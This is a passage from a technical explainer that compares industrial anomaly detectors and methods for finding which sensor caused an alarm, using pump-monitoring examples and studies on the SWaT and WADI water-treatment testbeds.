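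Finally, XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns the scores into one probability. It was trained on 6,931 days that staff had labelled by hand, 376 of them abnormal. This step is much harder to follow than the features, although some of the features are also hard to interpret. Few operators will know what a change in "permutation entropy" means for a turbine.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more anomalies with fewer false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1. Random ranking would score about 0.05 on the mixed data, 0.11 on the hydraulic data and 0.02 on the thermal data.

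| Detector | Mixed | Hydraulic | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor on raw series | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.072 |
| Local outlier factor on TAMIS features | 0.684 | 0.523 | 0.452 |
| Histogram method on TAMIS features | 0.656 | 0.596 | 0.191 |
| ASHES alone | 0.792 | 0.571 | 0.229 |
| TAMIS | 0.837 | 0.585 | 0.555 |
| Larger combination of detectors | 0.856 | 0.691 | 0.522 |

Most of the improvement came from the features. The local outlier factor, a standard method for detecting isolated points, tripled its score on the mixed data when given features instead of raw values. The choice of features also mattered: TAMIS scored only about 0.15 with catch22, a popular general-purpose set. The larger combination was somewhat more accurate on two of the three datasets, but TAMIS ran 2.4 times as fast.

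These results probably overstate TAMIS's performance a little. To score each day, Vautier and colleagues trained the final step on all the other labelled days, including later ones, which a live system could not do. When they trained TAMIS on the mixed data and applied it to the thermal data, its score fell by about 34%, compared with 53% for ASHES alone. The thermal data contain only 12 anomalies, so different results on a few days could change that ranking. The comparison on EDF's data did not include a deep network, because EDF wanted interpretable results on ordinary processors.

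Each day, TAMIS emails experts a short report of the highest-ranked anomalies. The experts confirm or reject each one in a visual interface, and their answers become labels for retraining. New production units start with a general model because they have no labels of their own.

Vautier and colleagues report that the main problem before TAMIS was the number of alarms, and that experts found the ranked report helped them decide more quickly what to investigate. Operational teams also confirmed that the explicit features pointed directly to likely physical causes, which the developers consider critical to the system's adoption. This feedback is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of users, the time saved or the alarm counts before and after, and six of its seven authors work for EDF.

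Ranking would matter for the pumps too. With 20 features for each of 400 sensors, the monitor would compare 8,000 values a day with their history. In stable operation, about 15 of them would set a three-year record each day by chance alone.

TAMIS's main weakness is that it examines each series separately. It would miss a bearing temperature that is normal at full load but worrying at half load, unless an engineer added a feature that combines temperature and load. But it could catch a stuck vibration sensor, because the sensor's daily standard deviation of 0 would be a record low.

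### An isolation forest with effect plots

An isolation forest splits the data again and again at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual point ends up alone after few splits, and a typical point after many. Paupério, Risca and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams*, applied a version that updates itself with each new reading to a Jacquard loom, a machine that weaves complex patterns. Its score is

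$$s = 2^{-E(D)/\log_2(\omega/\eta)}$$

where $E(D)$ is the average number of splits, $\omega$ is the number of recent points in memory and $\eta$ is a constant. If $\omega/\eta$ is 256, a point that takes eight splits scores 0.5 and one that takes four scores 0.71.

The score does not show why the detector raised the alarm, so Paupério and colleagues plot how each feature affects the score. For pump 37, the software would hold temperature, current and flow at their present values, try 20 vibration values across the recent range, and record how unusual each combination is. A flat curve means that vibration hardly affects the score at the moment. A curve that rises once vibration exceeds 3 mm/s means that the forest rates vibration above that level as more abnormal.

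On the loom, the anomaly score alone was of little practical use. Three electrical features became more important when the raw material changed between production runs, and at four other moments. At two of those four, the plots showed current balance rising while voltage stability fell, which Paupério and colleagues interpret as motor stress and voltage imbalance. At another, the curves were nearly flat. No inspection confirmed these interpretations. Work on bearing failures, which the loom does not detect by itself, was still under way.

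The method needs no labels and little computing power, so it suits a small device beside the machine. However, someone has to read the plots, and the plots can be misleading where data are sparse. A plot for the pump might include full flow at almost no motor current, which never happens. The forest also drops old data, so it may eventually classify slow wear as normal.

### A graph network with attention weights

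A graph neural network treats each sensor, pump or valve as a node and learns which other nodes help to predict it. The weights it gives to those other nodes are called "attention". *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of this kind and tests it on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers use for staged attacks. The network predicts 51 sensors and actuators from the previous minute of data. When the average prediction error is too high, the display highlights the nodes with the largest errors and draws arrows to and from them, with thicker arrows for stronger attention. The arrows are meant to show how the disturbance spread.

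With thresholds that gave the best balance of correct and false alarms, the network detected 15 of 41 attacks, while three kinds of autoencoder with similarly low false-alarm rates each detected five or six. With a different threshold method, designed to control false alarms as the plant changes, the network detected 20. In 15 of those 20 cases, the display highlighted the attacked component or one directly affected. In 12, the arrows agreed at least partly with known cause and effect.

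The highlighted nodes come from the prediction errors, so the figure of 15 is not evidence about attention. Only the 12 cases test the arrows, and the test was lenient. Koistinen and colleagues graded the arrows themselves, although they say they are not experts on the plant. They counted an arrow between the right components as partly correct even if it pointed the wrong way. They also gave the network a rough map of the plant's layout and then judged the arrows against the known layout, so some of the agreement comes from the map. They report no comparison with random arrows or simple correlations, so the study doesn't show how much attention adds.

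Without the map, many arrows connected pumps and valves that behaved alike, even when they were far apart and had no causal link. Koistinen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work arguing that attention learned purely from data can mislead operators about the cause. In their example, the map removed the meaningless arrows, but they warn that it can also remove useful ones.

The way the network uses attention weights is also a reason to doubt that they explain its alarms. The network multiplies each weight by a value it has learned for the other node, adds part of the predicted node's own history, and passes the result through two more layers. A large weight on a value near zero contributes almost nothing. Attention weights therefore show where the network could have drawn information from, but they don't establish why it raised the alarm.

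The arrows can still help an engineer decide where to look. In one attack, someone switched on a pump. The alarm highlighted a flow meter and two valves rather than the pump, but an arrow led from the flow meter to the pump. The arrows can also help developers. A version that used only network traffic detected nine attacks, but it repeatedly attributed them to the wrong controllers and its arrows made no sense, so Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it had found the attacks by chance.

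### A deep network explained afterwards

A deep network can learn from healthy data alone and needs the least process knowledge. Its alarm is a score. A separate attribution method can rank the sensors by their contribution to it, but Fung and colleagues found such rankings less accurate than earlier studies had suggested. It is also hard to predict from the network's design which faults it will miss, as happened with the diffuser faults at Salem.

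The table shows how three of these designs might report the worn bearing on pump 37. The pump is at half load, where the network predicts a vibration of 2.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.4 mm/s, and the sensor reads 3.2 mm/s.

| Detector | Alarm | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Vibration 3.2 mm/s; limit at half load 3.0" | What is causing the vibration |
| Feature-based detector | "Highest daily mean vibration in three years: 3.2 mm/s, previous record 2.9" | The cause, and whether an unusual load explains the record |
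| Deep network with sensor shares | "Score 2.6, threshold 2; vibration 86% of score" | The cause, the actual reading, and why the network expected less |

None of them identifies the bearing. The rule works only because an engineer set a separate limit for half load. A single limit of 4.5 mm/s for all loads would not have triggered an alarm. The feature-based detector would also have given a much weaker signal if the pump had reached 3.5 mm/s at full load last summer. The network's advantage in this case is that it accounts for load without being explicitly programmed to.

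### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on black-box models that are explained afterwards. She disputes the usual assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements and the data is properly prepared, she writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

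Cynthia Rudin's most relevant example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included repair notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could see how the models used the data, they found errors and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have.

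Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the black box perfectly, the plant could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, the operator can't tell which alarms belong to the other 10%. An engineer who suspects a fault has to check two models instead of one. A black box also makes it hard to account for information outside the data. An operator who knows that technicians replaced the bearing yesterday can judge how much to discount a vibration rule, but not how much to discount a black box's score of 2.6.

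She accepts that interpretable models take more skill and time to build, but considers this less expensive than a flawed model in high-stakes work. She proposes that organisations should not deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is that they should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Understanding a model does little for the operator if the model misses the fault. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which also argues for interpretable models, notes that in high-stakes decisions even one missed case may be too many. That point can equally support using a black box, if it catches a case that the simpler model would have missed.

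### Whether simpler models miss more faults

Recent comparisons give Rudin considerable support on accuracy. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested linear regression, which predicts each reading as a weighted sum of earlier ones, against 21 other detectors on six collections of single-series data. Linear regression had the best average rank on all three accuracy measures. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a feature-based detector, listing its score on a large public archive as 56.8, against 19.0 to 27.6 for three older deep networks. It also finds that newer ways of running deep networks can improve on those results.

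How much a deep network improves on a simpler detector depends on the type of fault. Yugay and colleagues scored detectors from 0 to 1, counting each anomaly once and requiring detection within five time steps. For isolated odd values, linear regression and the best deep network scored almost the same. For anomalies in the shape of a signal, the deep network scored 0.77 and linear regression 0.48. A pump fault that changes the pattern of vibration but not its overall level could fall into this group. For gradual trends, which look more like bearing wear, both scored poorly, with 0.31 for the deep network and 0.25 for linear regression.

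*Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) reports that a simple measure of recent variance ranked ahead of sophisticated deep detectors, with an average rank of 4.00. Large pre-trained models did better still after the researchers adapted them to anomaly detection, and the best had an average rank of 2.13. Older results that favor simple methods over deep learning may therefore not hold for newer models.

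How well a neural network compares with a simple method depends heavily on which simple method is chosen. On the Numenta benchmark of real and artificial data streams, *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that a recurrent neural network scored 0.81 on anomalies with known causes, while a classical seasonal forecasting method scored 0.38. Yugay and colleagues used the same benchmark and found that linear regression slightly outperformed a different recurrent network.

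Benchmarks can also be too easy to show whether a complex model helps. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), the size of the raw reading worked well as an anomaly score without any model. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. On the SWaT water-treatment data, linear regression scored 0.97 when an alarm on any reading in an attack counted as detecting the whole attack, but only 0.16 when each attack counted once and the alarm had to come within five time steps. The best deep network scored 0.05 under the stricter rule.

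A simple model can still be hard for a person to follow. If linear regression predicts four pump sensors from the previous 24 hourly readings, it has 388 coefficients. An engineer can trace exactly how any prediction arose, which is impossible in practice with a deep network, but nobody can hold 388 numbers in mind. Rudin suggests that people can handle only about seven items at once. Results for linear regression therefore show that complexity is often unnecessary, but they don't show that a short list of rules would work as well.

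Rudin's position is the better starting point for most plants, though test results can overturn it. Her claim about accuracy holds up well for sudden changes in meaningful readings, but less well for changes in shape. Her criticism of explanations fits what happened with the attention arrows. None of these comparisons measured whether operators made better decisions with the simpler model, which is what matters most for an alarm.

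### Conditions that favour each choice

A plant can turn Rudin's more modest proposal into a purchasing rule by asking any supplier of a complex monitor to run a simple one on the same seeded faults, at the same number of false alarms. Suppose the complex monitor detects 36 of 40 faults and the simple one detects 30. If the complex monitor caught everything the simple one did plus six more, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If it caught eight that the simple one missed but missed two that the simple one caught, the figure would be about 11%, and the plant should ask for more tests. It should also check which faults make up the difference, because detecting six more bearing faults may matter more than detecting six more brief sensor glitches.

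| Detector | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Physical equations | Known physics links the fault to quantities the plant already measures |
| Rules | Engineers can name the fault and its limit, and the operator has only minutes to act |
| Feature-based detector | Years of history, some labelled anomalies, and experts who can review a ranked list |
| Isolation forest with plots | No labels, little computing power, changing normal conditions, and an engineer with time to read the plots |
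| Graph network | Dozens of connected components, a reliable map of the plant, and engineers who will treat the arrows as leads |
| Deep network | Plenty of healthy data, and seeded-fault tests that show it catches important faults the simpler designs miss |

The plant with 100 pumps would do best with a mixture of detectors. The low-flow trip covers the blocked inlet, an equation for flow and current covers gradual loss of efficiency, and a feature-based detector with an added feature for vibration relative to load covers bearing faults. A deep network could run beside them for a few months without sending alarms to the control room, while engineers inspect the pumps it flags and count the real faults the other detectors missed.

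## Finding and checking which sensors caused an alarm

Attributions give each sensor a share of the anomaly score, but the largest share can go to a healthy sensor. Plant operators therefore have to test whether a supplier's attributions lead technicians to the fault.

### Four ways to divide the score

The simplest method ranks sensors by raw error, the squared difference between each reading and its predicted value. This calculation attributed 9 of pump 37's 10.5 points (86%) to vibration.

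Counterfactual replacement changes one reading and runs the model again. If the software resets pump 37's vibration to its normal value and leaves the other readings alone, the score falls from 2.625 to 0.375. Vibration therefore accounts for 2.25 of the original score, again 86%. The software can also start with all four readings at normal values and insert only the abnormal vibration. The two methods can give different results when sensors affect the score jointly.

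Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over all such replacements. The software starts with every sensor at a normal value, called the baseline, and switches the sensors to their actual readings one at a time. A sensor's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes, taken over every possible order:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

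Here $N$ is the set of all sensors, $S$ is a group of sensors already switched to their actual readings, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those sensors have switched. The fraction is the probability that the sensors before $i$ in a random order are exactly those in $S$.

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) explains that this is the only formula that meets four fairness conditions. Two of them are that sensors with equal effects get equal shares and that the shares add up to the total. The conditions don't determine which baseline to use. The calculation also becomes slow as sensors are added. Four sensors need 16 runs of the model, but 44 would need 17.6 trillion. SHAP, the standard software, therefore estimates the values from a sample of sensor groups.

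Gradient methods measure how fast the score changes when a reading changes slightly. Raising pump 37's vibration by a tenth of a standard deviation would add about 0.15 to the score, while the same change in bearing temperature would add 0.05. A saliency map, as engineers apply it to these monitors, multiplies each gradient by the reading itself. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from the baseline $b$ to the actual readings $x$:

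$$\text{share}_i = (x_i - b_i) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial x_i} \text{ along the path}$$

Both need access to the inside of the network, which a supplier may not give. LIME and LEMNA, like SHAP, need only the model's outputs. They change the inputs at random many times, fit a simpler model to the results, and use its coefficients as each input's share of the alarm.

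If the prediction for each of pump 37's sensors doesn't depend on the other sensors' readings, all four methods assign 86% to vibration. Most monitors, though, use the sensors to predict one another, so the methods can give very different answers.

### How a correct calculation can mislead

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same bearing normally agree, and the model predicts each from the other. They now read 0 and 3 standard deviations above the usual temperature. Each reading is 3 away from its prediction, so the sensors tie on raw error, with a squared error of 9 each. This example adds the squared errors instead of averaging them, so the total is 18.

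Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) break the tie. Sensor 1's actual reading equals its baseline of 0, so switching it from one to the other never changes the score. Switching sensor 2 from 0 to 3 raises the score from 0 to 18, whether it is switched before or after sensor 1. Sensor 2 therefore gets all 18 points and sensor 1 gets none.

That answer is right if sensor 2 is faulty, but wrong if the bearing has warmed up to 3 and sensor 1 is stuck at 0. The calculation is correct, but its baseline is based on a true temperature that is still 0. With a baseline of (3, 3), sensor 1 would get all 18 points instead. Integrated gradients give the same results as Shapley values here, and a saliency map also gives sensor 1 nothing because it multiplies the gradient by a reading of 0. All three methods can therefore miss a sensor stuck at its usual value.

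Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, propose a baseline that depends on the other sensors. To find sensor $j$'s share, their software searches past normal operation for the $K$ periods in which the other sensors looked most as they do now. It then inserts sensor $j$'s readings from those periods and averages the drop in the score:

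$$\text{share}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\text{score now} - \text{score with } j \text{ taken from period } k\bigr]$$

In normal operation, sensor 1 reads 3 whenever sensor 2 does, so replacing sensor 1's reading with 3 removes the whole score. Replacing sensor 2's reading with 0 also removes it, so both sensors get 18 points and tie again. The shares no longer add up to the score, but the tie is reasonable because the two readings show only that the sensors disagree.

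A third sensor can make it clear which sensor caused the alarm. Suppose it normally agrees with the other two, the model predicts each sensor from the average of the others, and the readings are 0, 3 and 3. The model predicts 3 for sensor 1 and 1.5 for each of the others, so the squared errors are 9, 2.25 and 2.25.

| Method | Sensors reading 0 and 3 | Sensors reading 0, 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 9 and 9 | 9, 2.25 and 2.25 |
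| Shapley values, baseline of 0 | 0 and 18 | 0, 6.75 and 6.75 |
| Shapley values, baseline of 3 | 18 and 0 | 13.5, 0 and 0 |
| Conditional attribution | 18 and 18 | 13.5, 3.4 and 3.4 |

Raw error and conditional attribution now rank the stuck sensor first. Shapley values with a baseline of 0 still assign it zero and divide the whole score between the two healthy sensors, so an extra sensor doesn't help if the baseline is wrong. The third sensor must also be independent, because the majority may be wrong if sensors 2 and 3 share a faulty power supply. Conditional attribution also requires records of normal operation at the new temperature.

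Control systems make the problem harder because they respond to a false reading and change the process. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an attack on SWaT, the water-treatment test plant, in which the attacker holds a feed tank's level sensor at a low value. The controllers act on that reading, and the tank overflows. By then other readings have changed, and some may have larger errors than the level sensor.

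### The 2024 test by Fung, Zeng and Bauer

Fung and colleagues published a systematic comparison in 2024. Earlier studies had covered few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the highest raw errors pointed to the right place in eight of ten attacks on SWaT, but the dataset contains 32. Hwang and Lee tested only two attacks.

The new test used 156 manipulations, each a false value for one sensor or actuator (a device such as a pump or valve that acts on the process). Of these, 43 came from SWaT and 24 from WADI, a water-distribution test plant. The other 89 came from a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, where the researchers changed the value by two to five standard deviations.

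They trained five kinds of detector. Linear autoregression and PASAD, a statistical method, treat each component separately. The other three, a convolutional network and two recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM), are deep networks that predict every component from the previous 50 time steps. Besides raw error, they tried eight attribution methods, including counterfactuals, SHAP, LIME, LEMNA and saliency maps.

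Their main measure is the average rank. For each manipulation, they list all components by share and divide the manipulated component's position by the number of components. An average rank of 0.2 means the manipulated component is, on average, a fifth of the way down the list. A random order would score about 0.5. The table shows the results for raw error at the moment of detection.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component first | Right component in first ten | Average rank |
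|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.38 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.19 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.17 |

Even with the deep networks, the right component had the largest raw error in only 24% to 39% of detected manipulations. Counting missed manipulations as failures lowers the convolutional network's figure from 39% to 26% (40 of 156). In a plant with 51 components, the networks' average ranks for the right component correspond to roughly seventh to tenth place.

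The two simpler detectors caught more manipulations with a less strict threshold but were much worse at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because these detectors ignore the relationships between components, so everything that reacts to a manipulation also looks abnormal. A detector that is easy to understand may therefore still misidentify where a manipulation occurred.

At the moment of detection, the more elaborate attribution methods (saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA) had worse average ranks than raw error for all three networks, mostly between 0.2 and 0.26. The same three methods had done best in an artificial test in which a single altered input was the only source of error. In that test, on SWaT with the convolutional network, saliency maps and SHAP ranked the altered input at 2.6 on average, while raw error ranked it at 16.4. The good results in the artificial test did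 not carry over to a plant whose components react to one another.

### When to compute the attribution

Timing explains part of the gap. The networks' input covers 50 time steps, which is 50 seconds at the water plants. If the alarm comes ten seconds into an attack, most of the input is still normal. If it comes after several minutes, other components have reacted and their errors may hide the original one. Of the convolutional network's 103 detections, 52 came in the first 50 time steps and 41 after 100 or more.

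Fung and colleagues therefore also computed attributions on an input that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the convolutional network and from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU, making LEMNA the best method. Nobody knows the starting time during a real fault, so an operator would not see these results, though they are possible in a later investigation.

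An engineer who doesn't know when a manipulation started can approximate the starting time by going back to the historian and trying several. Attribution can work even when there was no alarm. With the convolutional network and the known starting time, LEMNA's average rank for missed manipulations was 0.106, about the same as for detected ones, while the average rank for raw error was 0.334. If a pump fails without warning, running the attribution on the days before the failure is worthwhile.

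The pump monitor could have the same problem, even though it works in hours instead of seconds. If its model uses the last 24 hourly averages, an alarm two hours after a sudden fault is based on 22 hours of normal data and only two hours of data from after the fault. The monitor should recompute the shares with each new score and keep the earlier shares, so the engineer can see which sensor changed first.

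### Actuators and slow changes

Accuracy also depended on what was manipulated. For the three networks, raw error had an average rank of 0.15 to 0.16 for sensors but 0.31 or worse for actuators. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did very well on actuators with a continuous range (0.03 to 0.06) but poorly on those with fixed positions, such as open and closed (0.25 to 0.33). These figures use the known starting time. Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods treat a valve's position as a continuous number, although the valve never takes most of the values between its fixed positions.

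Manipulations were harder to attribute when they were small or affected several components at once. With the convolutional network, LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.07 for one manipulated component to 0.25 for several.

Slow changes matter most for a monitor meant to detect wear. One test in the chemical simulation compared a constant false value with one that drifted to the same level. The convolutional network took an average of 200 seconds to detect the constant value and 1,232 seconds to detect the drift. LEMNA's average rank at detection went from 0.117 for the constant value to 0.551 for the drift, which is no better than a random order, while raw error's went from 0.075 to 0.147. The comparison includes only five cases, all detected by all three networks, but it is a reason to keep raw error on the display for gradual faults.

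### Combining the methods

Since each method had different weaknesses, Fung and colleagues combined raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA. They put the three on a common scale and added them up. For actuators, they gave the last two extra weight:

$$\text{share} = s_{\text{raw error}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

with $\beta = 1$ for sensors and about 2.5 for actuators. The combination beat every single method at most of the times they tried. It worked best 25 to 50 seconds after detection, so a short wait was useful. They appear to have chosen the weight on the same manipulations they used to measure the gain, so a new plant should expect a smaller one.

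### How useful practitioners thought it would be

The researchers also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical displays from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). Each display listed some of a plant's 34 components, with a stated chance that the list left out the manipulated component.

Participants rated a list of ten components 1.57 for usefulness if it left out the right component 40% of the time, 2.86 at 20% and 4.29 at 5%. A list of two scored 2.86 at 20%, the lowest error rate offered for that length. A list of all 34 components, which could never leave out the right one, scored 2.43. The participants therefore preferred a fairly long list to a short one that was often wrong. The researchers put their combined method at about the middle error rate, where a list of 20 scored 3.14, or "moderately useful".

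Seven answers are only a first indication, and most participants worked in security, engineering or consulting rather than running a control room. The survey also measured opinions and did not test whether explanations improve decisions. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, by Fung, Zeng and Bauer, has since reported on 18 interviews with practitioners about alarms and AI.

### Later methods

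*ShaTS* groups all of a sensor's readings over time and switches them in or out together when calculating Shapley values. SHAP normally gives every reading at every second its own Shapley value and adds these up afterwards. The network that Franco de la Peña and colleagues used took 69 inputs over ten seconds, or 690 values, but grouping left only 44 sensors and actuators to compare. In most of the settings they tried, an attribution took less than a second, and longer inputs barely increased that time.

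The detector in the ShaTS paper caught 21 of 28 attacks on SWaT. The paper reports that ShaTS identified the attacked component in 14 of those 21 and SHAP in six. In the attack-by-attack results, however, ShaTS ranked the exact component first 13 times and SHAP five times, so each reported count seems to include a near miss. ShaTS identified the correct process stage, out of six, in 19 cases and SHAP in eight. In the attack that falsified a chemical sensor, which one of Fung's networks took more than 100 seconds to detect, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total attribution and SHAP gave it 17.8%.

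The improvement over SHAP is large, but 14 out of 21 cannot be compared with the 24% to 39% from 2024. The detector learned from labelled examples of attacks, which few plants have. Its training and test data also came from different parts of the same recordings, so it had usually seen part of an attack before the test. Finally, the researchers averaged the shares over the whole attack, which an operator cannot do when the alarm arrives.

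Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, looked at attacks on several components at once. They fit a factorization machine, a model with one term for each component and one for each pair:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

The weight $w_i$ measures the effect of component $i$ alone, and the product of the vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ measures the joint effect of components $i$ and $j$. In the example with two temperature sensors, a large pair term could give the technician a reason to compare them, but it would not identify which one is wrong.

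For SWaT attacks that involved several components, the new method ranked a correct component first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA. The detector had caught only eight of these attacks, so the difference is about one attack. Across all detected SWaT attacks, the new method had a worse average rank than SHAP (0.34 compared with 0.29). The comparison leaves out raw error, which in 2024 had outperformed SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of detection.

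The difference between the two plants may be the most useful result. With LSTM detectors of the same design, SHAP ranked the right component first in about 6% of cases on SWaT and 71% on WADI, where the test covered 14 attacks on single components. A supplier's success rate at one plant is therefore weak evidence of its success rate at another.

Among the newer methods, conditional attribution addresses the baseline problem most directly. Mishra and colleagues report that it identified causes more accurately than existing methods on SWaT and one other benchmark, with several kinds of detector. They also found that normal and abnormal periods overlap heavily in their software's similarity map of SWaT, so comparable normal periods are not always easy to find.

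After finding which sensor caused an alarm, operators still need to determine why its readings changed. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tested, in simulation, whether a model could tell equipment faults, weather and attacks apart. At the time of the alarm, the model labelled 58% of attacks as faults or weather. Six hours later, it labelled 73% of attacks correctly. Under the study's assumed costs, acting immediately on the most likely label cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm. A display that names a cause should therefore mark it as provisional.

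### Using attributions to repair a detector

Attributions can also help developers find out why a model makes mistakes. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jutte and Odyurt, 2026) studied a network that classified a small computer as normal, running without its fan, or receiving too little voltage. The network used only the computer's electrical current, in windows of 100 data points, and was right 83.78% of the time.

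The researchers split the current into five components because shares for 100 data points would have been hard to interpret. The components were the current's local level, its peaks, the size of its fluctuations, its slow changes and its fast changes. Five components have only 32 combinations, so the researchers could compute exact Shapley values. They replaced each left-out component with one from real training data to avoid unrealistic signals, such as one without any fast changes.

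The local level had the most influence, and its share dropped where the network made mistakes. Many of the mistakes fell in a narrow range of current that occurred with and without the fan. The researchers suspected that a longer window would often include several levels and so resolve the ambiguity. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with a 200-point window and 92.3% with a 400-point window, and the local level's share became more consistent.

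This is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful, but a developer who tried several window lengths would probably have found the same improvement. The study doesn't compare the two approaches, and its test data came from only six runs. A longer window can also delay alarms. If the pump monitor needed 96 hours of data instead of 24 to recognise a fault, it could miss the 28-hour limit for bearing faults.

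A developer should also check whether the model's idea of normal is out of date, because the shares may then describe a change in operation instead of a fault. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, do this with a single measure of how unusual a set of errors is:

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)$$

Here $r$ is the list of current errors, $\mu$ is their normal average, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each error normally varies and which errors vary together. Suppose two sensors' errors have a normal average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both errors are 3, $e$ is 4.7. If one is 3 and the other is −3, the raw errors are just as large, but $e$ is 90 because errors that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions.

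On SWaT, Shi and colleagues set a threshold that 1% of the normal training data exceeded, but for four of five detectors, 78% to 80% of the later normal data exceeded it. Refitting $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to recent data, the obvious repair, can improve or worsen detection. The chance that a random moment during an attack scored higher than a random normal one rose from 45% to about 79% for one detector on WADI, but fell from 89% to 52% for another on SWaT, close to the 50% that random scores would give.

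To decide whether to refit, they divide the typical value of $e$ over a recording by the value expected in normal operation. They leave the model alone if this ratio is below 3 and consider refitting if it is above 10. Refitting worsened all eight combinations of detector and dataset with ratios below 3 and improved four of the seven with ratios above 10. The test needs no labelled attacks, but it uses the complete recording, so it suits a periodic review better than a live alarm.

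### An acceptance test for attributions

The requirement that the right sensor rank in the top two for 90% of seeded faults does not specify which faults to use, when to compute the shares, or what to compare them with. The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Check | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Take a window of healthy data and treat the model's own prediction as the true reading, so that the error is zero. Change one sensor's input by two standard deviations. Repeat for each sensor. | The changed sensor comes first in 95% of windows |
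| Seeded faults | Include sudden offsets, slow drifts, stuck sensors and wrong valve positions. Use the shares available when the alarm appears. | The expected sensor is among the first two in 45 of 46 detected faults |
| Changed operation | Freeze one sensor at its half-load value and move the pump to full load. | The frozen sensor comes first in 9 of 10 trials |
| Repeatability | Run the attribution 20 times on the same alarm. | The same sensor comes first at least 19 times |
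| Comparison | Rank the same alarms by raw error. | The supplier's method is right more often |

The calculation check follows the artificial test by Fung and colleagues. It can reveal a programming error or an unsuitable method, but passing it is little evidence of how the method will perform on real faults. The check with changed operation recreates the example of the stuck temperature sensor, and a method with a fixed average baseline may well fail it. Repeatability matters because SHAP, LIME and LEMNA all use random samples.

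The test report should count missed faults. Suppose the testers seed 60 faults, the monitor detects 46, and the expected sensor is among the first two listed for 45 of them. The attribution is correct for 98% of the detected faults, but only 75% of the seeded faults led to an alarm with the expected sensor in the first two. The report should also give results for each type of fault. If 30 of the 46 detected faults are bearing faults, a display that always lists vibration first would be right 65% of the time without any calculation.

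Mishra and colleagues provide two further measures. The first is the share of the total attribution that the right sensor receives. In the ShaTS results, one attacked component ranked first with 91.7% of the total and another ranked first with only 9.1%, so an engineer should trust the second ranking much less. The second measure combines how early the right sensor appears near the top of the list with how consistently it stays there. Suppose a fault lasts 40 hours, and the right sensor first appears near the top after 10 hours and is there for 24 hours in total. It scores 0.75 for earliness and 0.6 for persistence, and the combined score is their harmonic mean, 0.67.

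If the supplier's method does no better than raw error, the plant should use raw error. It costs nothing extra, and a technician can check it against the readings on the display.

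## Presenting an alarm so that the operator can act on it

Even an accurate attribution is of little use if the operator has learned to ignore the monitor. How far an operator can trust an alarm depends largely on how rare faults are, so the first step in designing an alarm is to count the faults.

### Why most alarms are false

The monitor scores 100 pumps every hour, or 876,000 times a year. If 0.1% of healthy scores exceed the threshold, the operators get about 876 false alarms. Suppose 20 real faults occur in the year and the monitor detects 90% of them, which is 18, with one alarm for each. Only 18 of the 894 alarms are then real, or 2%. In general,

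$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{dF}{dF + fN}$$

where $F$ is the number of faults, $d$ the share of them detected, $N$ the number of healthy scores and $f$ the false-alarm rate.

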